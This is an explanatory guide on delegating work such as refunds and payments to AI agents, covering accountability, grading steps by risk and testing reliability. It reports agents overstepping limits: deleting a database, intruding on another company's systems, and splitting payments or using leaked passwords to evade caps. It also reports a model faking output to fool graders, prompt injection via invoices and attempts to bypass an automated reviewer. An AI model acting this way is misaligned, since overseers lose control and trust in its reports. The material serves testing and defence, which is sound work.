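### Blame without control

Even when the company pays, people inside it will want to know whose fault the mistake was. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

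One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it look shut, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged what was happening in the reactor, and much of the blame fell on them. They did make mistakes, but other people had designed the panel that misled them.

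Naming an accountable owner can make someone answerable for decisions they have little time to check. Suppose a shop makes one member of staff responsible for approving 300 refunds in a shift of seven and a half hours. She has 90 seconds for each, without breaks. The agent shows her a two-line summary, and her manager measures how many she clears. If a fraudster collects £4,000 through false claims, the log will list her as the approver of every one.

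Elish's argument suggests that an accountable owner is genuine only if they have information, time, competence and the power to stop the action. If any of these is missing, the company can use the name in the register only to assign blame.

The information must include the original evidence, such as the photographs and the order history, because the agent's summary can steer the decision. Some information about an agent's actions may not exist in usable form. Mitchell and colleagues note that even a simple-looking question, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice. If the owner needs the answer to do her job, the organisation should restrict the agent to actions whose reasons she can check.

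The organisation can estimate how long the checks will take by having a competent person do them properly on 20 cases, then multiplying the average time per case by the expected number of cases. If the total exceeds the hours available, the organisation needs more staff, fewer cases that require approval, or an agent with less authority.

Competence is harder to maintain. An owner's skills fade with disuse, and someone who learned the job alongside the agent may never have had them, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. The organisation should at least ask whether the owner could recognise a wrong result without the agent's help.

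A person who reviews an AI agent's decisions needs the power to overrule them, and both the software and the workplace have to allow it. If the software pays a claim before the reviewer sees it, her disagreement changes nothing. An employee who gets a warning every time she delays the queue will also soon stop delaying it.

An owner can pass this test without approving every action. For a step the agent performs alone, such as looking up orders, she needs to see the results regularly, understand them, and be able to switch the agent off or narrow what it may do. If the person closest to the work lacks that power, accountability should move up to somebody who has it. At the refund desk, that is probably the manager who set the target of 300.

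### Why two agents may not count as two people

Some controls require more than one accountable person. In most finance departments, one employee enters a supplier's bank details and another approves the payment. Theft then requires two people to conspire, and a mistake goes through only if both of them miss it. Accountants call this separation of duties.

An agent with permission to both create and approve a payment defeats the control that requires two people, even if the company's procedures still list two steps. This can easily happen by accident. If the agent creates a payment through one employee's login and approves it through another's, the payment system will record two people. An agent should therefore have its own login, and the payment system should refuse an approval from the login that created the payment.

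A company might instead use one agent to create payments and another to approve them. How much protection this adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each misses one false invoice in ten and their mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred will get past both. But suppose they run on the same model, and the second agent misses 80% of the false invoices that the first one missed. Eight in a hundred will then get past both, only two fewer than would get past a single agent.

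The 80% figure is invented, but shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider were more likely to agree when wrong. Larger and more accurate models also had strongly correlated errors, even across providers, so buying the second agent from a different provider may help less than hoped.

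Fraud makes the problem worse, because a false invoice may contain hidden text written to manipulate a model, and text that works on one agent will probably work on an identical agent. An administrator who can edit both agents' instructions can also, in effect, create a payment and approve it.

A second agent may still be useful as an extra filter, but it should not replace the second person in a control designed for two people. Ordinary software with fixed rules is often a better check on an agent than a second agent is, because it fails in different ways from the first. For example, a rule that blocks any payment to a bank account less than a week old works however persuasive the invoice is.

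### Should decisions about people stay with people?

Where the law leaves the matter open, an organisation has to decide whether an agent may make decisions such as who loses an account, a bonus or a place on a training course. Some hold that such decisions should stay with people on principle. The lawyer Thomas Helbing writes in his commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that Article 22 protects the individual against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision", and he connects it with human dignity. On this view, an employer owes an employee a decision from someone who can listen to her, understands what losing a job means and has to justify the choice.

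People who favour human decisions often have accuracy in mind as well. ITPro reports that Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 947, said AI systems are prone to errors, bias and misjudgements, and also that AI must remain a tool under human control. A sufficiently accurate system would resolve the concern about mistakes, but no test result would resolve the objection that a person deserves to be judged by another person.

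One objection to reserving decisions for people is that people are biased and inconsistent too. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied how New York judges decided which defendants to release before trial. They estimated that an algorithm could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. This was a simulation, and predicting crime is only part of what a judge has to weigh, but it shows that human decisions can do great harm. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argued that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better than a right to a human one.

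A good appeal process may also protect people better than an employee who approves every decision with little scrutiny. Suppose the shop's agent would refuse 1,000 refund claims, 50 of them wrongly. An employee who clicks through all 1,000 might catch five of the mistakes. If the agent instead refused claims alone but customers could easily appeal, perhaps half of the 50 would do so, and a person with time to read those 25 complaints properly might reverse 20 of the refusals.

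However, the other 25 customers get nothing, and they are unlikely to be a random half. People who are busy, unsure of the language or used to being refused are probably less likely to appeal. An appeal also comes after the harm. For a refund this means a week's delay, but a dismissed employee may have missed her rent by the time anybody hears her case.

The case for having a person decide before the agent acts is stronger when harm comes quickly or is hard to repair, or when the people affected may never learn that they have something to contest. Elsewhere, an appeal can be the better safeguard, provided that whoever hears it passes the same test as any accountable owner and reads the customer's account before the agent's. People who object on principle to an agent making the decision will not accept an appeal as a substitute. An organisation that agrees with them should openly reserve the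 decision for a person and pay for the staff time. It should not let the agent decide and have an employee sign, because this gives up the speed of automation and leaves the customer believing that somebody considered her case.

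## Grading each step by stakes, reversibility and ambiguity

Once the organisation has set aside the steps that a person must perform, it has to grade the rest by how badly things could go if an agent did them. Published guides broadly agree on the criteria. The software company GitLab tells managers to sort steps by stakes and reversibility, and to give agents work whose output people can check. Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool* uses repeatability, impact, time sensitivity and how easily people can spot errors. These criteria are hard to apply consistently. For example, one manager may call a refund low-risk because the sum is small, while another calls it high-risk because it can't be reversed.

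Graders often differ because they assume different facts. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes by how far someone could undo their effects. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of the draft labels, the new rating matched the old one for 75 and was higher for 67. These figures don't measure how often independent graders would disagree, because Sufi had co-written the paper and mostly approved ratings that an AI system proposed. Some of the differences came from different assumptions about whether outsiders had seen a change and who could undo it. Two graders should therefore write down the facts about a step separately before either chooses a grade. If their grades differ, they can compare those facts first.

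### Stakes

Stakes are the size and spread of the harm if a step goes wrong. Graders should record the largest loss that one mistake could cause, how many people the agent could affect before somebody stops it, and who would bear the harm. Both graders also need to use the same fixed thresholds, which matters more than the exact sums chosen. The shop might call a step low-stakes if the total loss would stay under £200 and no outsider would be harmed, high-stakes if the loss could exceed £5,000 or the mistake could damage anyone's health, job or legal position, and medium otherwise.

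Graders should multiply the loss per mistake by the number of mistakes the agent could make before anyone stopped it. They can easily forget repetition, because a person rarely makes the same mistake thousands of times before noticing. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, says the real threat is mistakes that happen "quietly, quickly, and at scale". Suppose the agent may give customers a £5 credit when a parcel arrives late, and a fault in the delivery data makes every parcel look late. At 20 credits a minute, the agent will issue 10,000 wrong credits, worth £50,000, in a little over eight hours. If the credit tool enforced a daily limit of £500, the agent would stop after 100 credits, and the step would be medium-stakes.

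Harm to outsiders needs its own entry, because the shop can choose to accept its own losses but can't make that choice for a customer. If the agent wrongly charges a customer £80, for example, the shop's accounts may show a gain.

When a harm has no obvious price, graders could use the signs of high stakes listed in Partnership on AI's 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. These include access to sensitive personal or financial data, messages that could create legal liability, effects on health or safety, and changes to critical code. The report classes summarising content as low-stakes, which is too lenient if someone will decide a case from the summary, as the approver of the torn-lining claim might.

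### Reversibility

An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state before a mistake does harm. The graders need to know whether a copy or record of that state exists, who can restore it, how much that would cost, and whether anyone will notice the mistake in time to prevent the harm.

Waghmare and Sufi set a strict standard for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, and whoever acted must already be able to restore it without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. An audit log alone may not meet this standard, because it can record the earlier state in full without giving anyone the power to restore that state.

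An action is compensable if the organisation can't restore exactly what was there before but can make up for the mistake with money or effort. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive, and graders should do the same. Taking back 10,000 wrong credits at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours of staff time, so the shop would probably write off the money.

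When an agent edits the shop's written refund policy, the edit may not be fully reversible, even if the system saves every version. Any member of staff can restore the old text in a minute, but doing so also deletes any paragraph a colleague has added since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. Restoring the whole saved file always lost the later changes, while merging the versions kept them if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. Where the edits overlapped, the merge left the conflict unresolved.

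The policy edit also can no longer be fully undone once somebody relies on the new text. If the agent raised the refund limit from £100 to £1,000 and staff paid three large claims under the new limit, restoring the file would not bring back the money. An edit to a draft that nobody uses yet should therefore be graded less severely than the same edit to the live policy.

A step is reversible in practice only if staff can notice a mistake and respond before the undo window closes. For example, a bank might hold a shop's payments to customers for 24 hours, during which the shop can cancel them free of charge. If staff check payments every 12 hours, they see each one with at least 12 hours left to cancel it. Checking every 24 hours is too slow, because if a payment is made just after one check, staff won't see it until moments before the bank releases it.

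If the shop notices mistakes only when the bookkeeper reconciles the account at month end, the hold rarely helps. With payments spread evenly over a 30-day month, only about one in 30 would still be on hold. The rest are effectively irreversible. The shop can ask for its money back, as it might with the duplicate £80 refund, but it depends on the customer's cooperation or a legal claim. Graders should use past errors to estimate how long it takes to notice a mistake, because a scheduled check may miss some.

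Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that an email to a customer is irreversible once she has read it. A correction may reduce the harm, but if the email contained another customer's address, she still knows it. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

Most wrong emails do little damage, though. A misspelt name can't be undone once the email is sent, but it does almost no harm, so reversibility and stakes need separate grades. The shop can also hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that they can be cancelled, but this helps only if a person or a program checks them during that time.

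### Ambiguity

Ambiguity is how far the available information leaves the right answer open to judgement. Graders should find out whether anyone can state the correct answer and whether a second person can check it. The shop could give two experienced staff the same 20 past cases and compare their decisions. If they agree on 19 and can point to the rule or document that settles each one, ambiguity is low. If they agree on only 12, the shop has no reliable set of answers to test an agent against.

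A difficult step may have little ambiguity. Working out the sales tax on an order that ships to three countries is hard, but it has one right answer that a colleague can verify. Deciding whether a torn lining is a fault or ordinary wear takes seconds, but sensible people may disagree on the answer.

Some steps have a definite answer that nobody at the shop can check. A customer's photograph may be of her own coat or may be one she found online, and staff may have no way to tell which. Graders should treat such a step as ambiguous because its errors are likely to go unnoticed. Microsoft recommends that a person validate the output or do the work by hand when errors could be subtle, and gives incorrect spreadsheet formulas as an example.

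A vague rule can also cause ambiguity, which the organisation can reduce by rewriting the rule. If the shop refunds any tear that a customer reports with a photograph within 14 days, staff no longer have to judge whether the tear is a fault or wear. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), recommends dividing a task further if its output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify. But deciding whether to make an exception for a loyal customer still takes judgement, however finely the shop divides the work around it.

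### The AI Decision Matrix

A company can combine these criteria into a small grid. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing by Sebastian, Weill and colleagues for the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), presents one called the AI Decision Matrix. Its two dimensions are ambiguity, meaning how clearly data determines the answer, and risk, meaning the consequences of a wrong decision, including how hard it is to reverse.

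The matrix also divides each decision into three activities. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Acting means gathering information, comparing options, recommending or authorising one, and carrying it out. Learning means monitoring the results, answering for them and improving the process. The examples come from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

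| Type of decision | Ambiguity and risk | How people and AI share it | Example at One New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low ambiguity, low risk | People frame it in advance; AI acts and learns while a process owner watches for patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low ambiguity, high risk | People set the limits, monitor the AI and handle exceptions; a named risk owner is responsible for learning | Upgrading a customer's plan or opening a support ticket |
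| Exploratory | High ambiguity, low risk | People and AI frame it together; people monitor the AI's work and do the learning | Generating ideas and content for campaigns |
| Strategic | High ambiguity, high risk | Executives frame it and do the learning; AI supports the acting | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

All four functions in the model by Parasuraman and colleagues, from acquiring information to carrying out the action, fall within "acting". Framing and learning cover the work before and after acting. If a manager automates only the acting at the refund desk, people still have to write the policy that the agent applies, notice when false claims are rising, and change the policy in response.

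One New Zealand's leaders also set an absolute rule that the company must never get a customer's price wrong. The company uses this rule to decide which customer interactions to automate and which need a person. The rule is easier to apply than a grade because staff only have to ask whether a step could result in a wrong price. Neither an agent nor a person can guarantee perfect accuracy, so a company that adopts the rule should probably have ordinary software insert prices from the price list. One New Zealand also introduces its agents to small groups first and checks the results before expanding their use.

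Sebastian and colleagues drew on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The interviews show how executives describe their companies' practice, but not whether the matrix leads to better decisions, which would require a comparison with companies that don't use it. One New Zealand also approved the material about itself. Its agents cut the time to select customers for a campaign by 60% and resolve more than 60% of questions in its app, but neither figure measures how often the agents are wrong.

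The grid is simpler because it merges stakes and reversibility into risk, but this also hides a difference that affects the kind of oversight a step needs. A £40,000 supplier payment that the bank holds for three days is high-stakes but reversible if staff check it in time, while an email telling one customer that her coat will arrive on Tuesday is low-stakes but irreversible. A manager might reasonably call both "medium risk", although the payment needs a check within three days and the email probably needs none.

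With only two risk levels, a £6,000 mistake and a £6 million mistake may both count as high-risk. Labelling a whole decision can also hide differences between its steps. One New Zealand's example of a consequential decision covers both upgrading a plan, which may change what a customer pays, and opening a support ticket, which staff can presumably just close. Because the briefing defines high risk by financial, operational or reputational impact, a manager could overlook harm to customers that doesn't affect the company.

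### What a longer list adds and costs

Tomašev and colleagues describe tasks by eleven characteristics: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Criticality is close to stakes, while uncertainty, verifiability and subjectivity cover different parts of ambiguity. Separating these parts helps the shop find the right remedy, such as better evidence for the doubtful photograph or somebody whose taste it trusts for a logo.

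Graders might miss a risk if they don't consider a task's contextuality, meaning how much background information it requires and how sensitive that information is. An agent that reads a customer's whole history to judge one claim could also leak that history.

But at two minutes a rating, grading a shop's 40 steps on 11 characteristics instead of three would take each grader nearly 15 hours instead of four, and tired graders will probably start copying answers from one step to the next. Some of the characteristics, such as duration and cost, also have more to do with whether delegation is worthwhile than with how much harm a mistake would do.

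Tomašev and colleagues propose a "complexity floor", below which tasks with low criticality, high certainty and short duration may skip the full delegation procedure. An organisation that adopts this idea should add reversibility to the conditions, because even a very short task, such as deleting a file, can be hard to undo.

Partnership on AI uses a shorter list for a narrower purpose, deciding how much real-time monitoring an agent needs. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, so it matters where an organisation uses it. The report lists stakes, reversibility and affordances (what an agent's design enables it to do), but not ambiguity. An agent that chooses its own tools, remembers earlier sessions and plans at length is more likely to fail in subtle or cascading ways.

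The report lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. This is a good default because it saves graders from investigating every action. They can lower the grade for a payment on hold once they show that staff catch mistakes in time.

Most organisations can probably grade every step on just stakes, reversibility and ambiguity, and consult the eleven characteristics only when a step is high-stakes or the graders disagree.

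### Grading the permission instead of the task

Graders should assess each step by the worst credible effect of the permissions it gives the agent, not by the intended task. An effect is credible if an ordinary mistake, a misread instruction or a malicious message could cause it with the agent's existing access. For example, an agent asked only to find an order could overwrite thousands of delivery addresses if it uses a staff login that can also edit records. Replit's coding tool had enough access to delete a database, and in July 2025 it did so without permission, as IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) recounts.

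Deliberate attacks are another reason for the rule. Tomašev and colleagues describe the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks an agent into misusing valid credentials. The attacker can try to use anything the login allows, not only what the shop's intended task requires.

A step's grade can change even when the task stays much the same. At One New Zealand, marketing content is low-risk because people can correct mistakes before they matter. The marketing teams are now developing agents that run whole campaigns and adapt them to customers' behaviour, which Sebastian and colleagues describe as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions. The agents may write the same content as before, but people won't necessarily check it before customers see it.

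The rule gives managers a practical way to lower a grade, which is to narrow the permission:

| Step | Permission at first | Worst credible effect | Narrower permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order | A staff login that can also edit records | The agent overwrites thousands of addresses | A login that can only read orders |
| Judge the claim | Access to every customer's file | The agent reveals one customer's details to another | Access only to the file for this order |
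| Pay the refund | Any sum to any account | A fraudster receives thousands of pounds | Up to £100, only to the card that paid for the order, with a daily limit |
| Reply to the customer | Any text to any address | The agent promises thousands of customers money | Approved wording, only to the customer who placed the order |

After changing the permissions, the shop should grade the steps again and test that the software enforces the limits. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally reads data, may not be safe, because it can call functions that do more than read. Their system grades a tool by its broadest effect and lowers the grade only for narrow uses that someone has defined. It puts any action it does not recognise in the most severe class.

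Many tools come with labels such as "read-only", but these do not replace grading. Waghmare and Sufi compared such labels with their own classes for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. For 20 tools, the labels implied that no approval was needed, but their classes required it. The classes were drafts, so the labels may sometimes have been right, but somebody should check the labels before an agent relies on them.

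Averages can also make a grade too low. If the average refund is £30 but the payment tool accepts £5,000, the stakes depend on the £5,000. Averaging the grades of several steps causes the same problem. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents software that scores how far someone could undo each action an agent proposes. Actions with an exact inverse can score up to 1. Some actions are reversible only while a condition holds, as when a payment is still on hold, and score 0 once it no longer does. Actions that can only be compensated for lose part of their score, while those that irreversibly use something up or have effects outside the system score 0.

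The software gives a sequence of actions the score of its least reversible one:

score of the sequence = min(score of action 1, score of action 2, …)

When one agent performs several steps, an organisation can grade them together by taking the worst grade for each criterion. Kang and colleagues' software does this for reversibility. If an agent takes four fully reversible actions, each scored 1, and one irreversible action, scored 0, the average is 0.8, which would just meet their threshold for letting an action through. Their software uses the minimum, which is 0, and would block it. The organisation should keep stakes, reversibility and ambiguity separate, since a combined score would let low ambiguity offset high stakes.

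A poor grade should not automatically rule out delegation. A shop that blocked every irreversible action, for example, could not let its agent send email. Kang and colleagues tested their software with six models on simulated customer service tasks in three areas. It improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and area, and the stronger agents often did worse with it. The task score did not measure how much harm the software prevented, so we cannot tell from the test whether the extra safety was worth the lost performance.

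## Testing whether the agent is reliable enough

Once an organisation has graded a step and narrowed the agent's permissions for it, it needs to measure how often the agent gets the step wrong. Published scores can help it choose which agents to try, but they aren't enough to establish whether an agent is good enough for a particular step. They average over many kinds of task, come from tests on tidier material than most offices have, and seldom reflect the consequences of a mistake.

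### What published scores measure

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in which people work mainly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). For 220 of these, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and by a professional. The best model at launch in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of the comparisons. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026, for GPT-5.2 Pro. Current models may do better, but the tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, include no GDPval score.

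*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. It tests agents on 240 projects, such as product animations and floor plans, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. The average project had taken a person 29 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Import AI (2026) put the best result at 16.1% in July 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now lists Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

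Neither score is much use for judging how well an agent would handle refunds. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaves out work involving direct contact with clients, such as customer service. GDPval leaves out tasks that need personal data, a company's own software or communication between people, and refunds need all three.

Both tests also give the agent everything it needs in one message with a few files. Brand and Burnham point out that real work usually involves back-and-forth to establish what somebody wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A third test, APEX-Agents, adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects to tasks in banking, consulting and law. The best model scored 30% in February 2026, but the extra material may not explain the low score,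 because the test's creators also made the tasks deliberately hard for models.

A pass rate also doesn't distinguish an ugly slide from a dangerous recommendation. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. The experts most often called it usable but weaker. They rated about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, for example because the work insulted a customer or recommended fraud. That would be at most about 2% of all GPT-5's work, which is low if somebody will read the draft before it is used but alarming if the agent sends its own emails.

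### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and few organisations would delegate a step at that success rate. The 80% horizon, at which one task in five still fails, is much shorter. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

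Newer models have longer horizons, but METR warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March it had corrected its method, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

Outside software work, a task's length may also be a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. The agents could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours. On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The shop's staff need about six minutes to judge a damage claim, but this does not mean that an agent will judge it well.

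### Building a local test

The shop should start by collecting two sets of past claims. The first is a random sample of recent claims, which it can use to estimate how often the agent will be wrong in ordinary work. The second contains rare and difficult claims picked by staff, such as those involving gifts, very old orders or photographs copied from the internet, and those the shop itself once got wrong. The second set helps the shop find the agent's weaknesses, but the shop can't use it to estimate the error rate in ordinary work, where hard claims are far less common.

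Many tests are too easy because the easiest cases to collect have complete files and were closed quickly by staff. If 95 of 100 test claims are straightforward, an agent can score 95% while failing every doubtful one. The shop should remove the original decision and any staff notes from each file, since the agent could copy the answer from them. Whoever writes the agent's instructions should try them out on claims that are not in the test.

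Next, the shop has to establish the right answers. Two experienced staff members independently decide each claim using the original evidence, and a third settles any disagreement. Some disagreements will remain, as they do among experts. GDPval's graders, for example, agreed with one another 71% of the time. If sensible people still disagree about a claim after discussing it, the shop should leave that claim out of the accuracy score and use it to test whether the agent asks for help.

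The staff should decide before they see the agent's answer, because somebody who first reads a fluent explanation of why a torn lining is ordinary wear may well find the photograph consistent with it. When graders compare finished work, hiding the agent's name doesn't always conceal which work is the agent's. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the labels but warned that experts could still have recognised some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The shop can avoid most of this problem by comparing only the decision and the sum first, then grading the wording.

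Using another model as the grader would save time, but an automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety was too lenient on two newer models. The Center had adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude. A grader had to open the 3D model file to notice. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so a shop could use something similar to compare two versions of its agent, but not to decide whether either is good enough.

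### Measuring the staff too

An error rate of 4% is hard to judge until the shop knows how often its own staff are wrong. Staff who did not help set the answers should judge the same claims, with the time and information they normally have. They will probably take more care than usual if they know it is a test, so it is better to mix the claims into their ordinary queue on a copy of the system that cannot pay anyone.

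Small differences between the agent and the staff may be due to chance. Suppose the staff get 12 of 300 claims wrong and the agent gets 6 wrong. If both had the same true error rate, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in seven. The shop could reasonably conclude that the agent is unlikely to be much worse than the staff, but it would need more claims to show that the agent is better.

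### The shadow run

Testing the agent on past claims shows how it handles work that somebody has already tidied up. In a shadow run, the agent works on new claims as they arrive, but nobody uses its output. The shop gives it read-only access, or a copy of the payment tool that records instructions without sending money. Staff handle the same claims as usual and can't see what the agent proposes. Afterwards, a third person examines each disagreement without knowing which decision was the agent's.

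That person should also check a sample of the claims on which the agent and the staff agreed, because both may have missed the same forged photograph. The run needs to last long enough to include the shop's difficult periods, such as the weeks after Christmas, when many claims concern gifts.

A shadow run can reveal problems that don't appear in past files, such as photographs that arrive a day after the complaint or an order system that stops responding. It can't show how customers would react to the agent's replies, since they never receive them, or how staff will behave once they can rely on the agent.

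The shop should then sort the errors by severity, using limits that it set before the run:

| Severity | Example | Errors in 300 claims | Most the shop will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | The agent pays a fraudster or reveals another customer's address | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | The agent refuses a valid claim | 5 | 6 |
| Minor | The agent writes an accurate but clumsy reply | 14 | 30 |

This agent made 19 errors, so its overall accuracy is about 94%. Another agent with four errors would score nearly 99%, but the shop should reject it if two of the four were payments to fraudsters.

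### How many cases are enough?

Finding no serious error in 300 claims doesn't mean that the agent never makes one. If its true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At the shop's 40 claims a week, the rule gives these figures:

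| Cases without a serious error | What they support | Time needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | A serious error rate below about 10% | Less than a week |
| 300 | Below 1% | Seven and a half weeks |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | Almost a year and a half |

A rate just under 1% would still allow about 20 serious errors a year at this shop. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take so long that the refund policy, and probably the model, would change first. Testing can't rule out rare disasters in a small business, so the shop has to limit the damage they could do, for example by capping each refund at £100.

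With one serious error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so 300 cases support only the conclusion that the serious error rate is below 1.6%. If the shop corrected the agent's instructions and ran the same 300 claims again without errors, it still could not conclude that the rate was below 1%, because it had adjusted the agent to fit those claims. It would need to test the agent on new claims.

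The rule also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the work the agent will do, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. The second assumption often fails. Suppose the 300 claims cover 30 kinds of product, with ten claims for each, and the agent gets all ten claims for each kind either right or wrong. The shop then has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 10% rather than 1%. Testing more kinds of product would help the shop more than adding claims about the same kinds.

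### Long chains and repeated runs

An agent that rarely fails at a single step can still fail often at a whole job. If an agent gets each of a job's 20 steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 0.99²⁰ = 82% of jobs without an error. That share could be as high as 99% if the errors all fall in the same jobs, for instance those with illegible invoices, or as low as 80% if no two errors fall in the same job. An organisation should therefore test the agent on whole jobs as well as on single steps.

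An agent may also give different answers to the same claim on different days. If it judges a claim correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent from run to run, the chance that it gets the claim right in all of eight runs is only 0.9⁸ = 43%. A customer who is refused once might succeed by writing again. The shop can find out how often the agent's answers change by running each test case several times, but not from a single score of 90%.

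Correlated errors make the agent more consistent but harder to check by running it again. At the extreme, it could get 90% of claims right in all eight runs and the other 10% wrong in all eight. A second run would then never expose a mistake, because it would repeat the first answer. If the errors were independent and the agent could only pay or refuse each claim, two runs would both be wrong on only 1% of claims, so investigating every disagreement would catch most of the errors.

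### Does the agent know when to ask?

Accuracy tests usually contain enough information to reach an answer, but real claims often don't. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on tasks where information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory, and the agents discover these problems only as they work. Coding agents that solved complex tasks with full information did badly when they had to recognise such gaps. Some confidently believed something false and never noticed a gap, some noticed they were unsure but still got the answer wrong, and others asked broad, imprecise questions.

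The benchmark scores agents on two things. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of real gaps that it asks about. The score, called Ask-F1, combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The shop could build a similar test by taking 40 past claims and removing an essential detail, such as the order number or the delivery date, from ten. Suppose the agent asks one question on each of 16 claims, and eight of the questions are about the missing details. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 80% and its score is 0.62. An agent that asked about all 40 claims would have perfect recall but a score of only 0.4, and one that never asked would score 0.

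The formula gives equal weight to an unnecessary question and a silent guess. With a refund, the question wastes a minute of somebody's time, while the guess could send money to the wrong person. The shop should therefore look at recall separately and check what the agent did in the two cases where it failed to ask.

An agent's stated confidence is not a substitute for this test. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, and the Center for AI Safety found its agents too optimistic about their own work. If the shop wants the agent to refer every claim on which it is less than 90% confident, it must first check that the agent is right on at least 90% of the remaining claims.

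The test should include cases where the agent asks a question and nobody replies. OpenAI says that in this situation GPT-6 Astra continues on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits when a decision has major consequences. The shop needs to find out whether the agent would wait for a reply before issuing an £80 refund, and to do so before customers start using it.

*HiL-Bench* also suggests that training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. Training a fairly small model on a reward based on the score improved both its questions and its success at the tasks, and the gains carried over to other kinds of work.

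### Does it stay within its authority?

An agent may be accurate, ask sensible questions and still exceed its permissions when they prevent it from finishing a task. Ordinary test cases seldom reveal this because the agent can complete them without breaking a rule. Testing for it requires a task that the agent can complete only by breaking one.

OpenAI built a test of this kind after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. It gave models difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in the public product, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In another test, OpenAI purposely made it possible for agents to bypass its automated reviewer, a system that can block their actions. Astra never tried to, even when it could not otherwise complete the task.

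These are a developer's results for its own model, and staying within bounds on a cybersecurity task may not carry over to refunds. The refund shop can run its own version of the test on a copy of its systems with no real money or customers. For example, it could give an agent with a £100 limit a valid claim for £140. The agent should refer the claim to a person, but it might instead pay £70 twice, edit the policy file, or use a staff password the testers left in an old message. The testers should record attempts as well as successes. If the payment tool blocks the second £70, the agent has still tried to evade its limit and may do so elsewhere.

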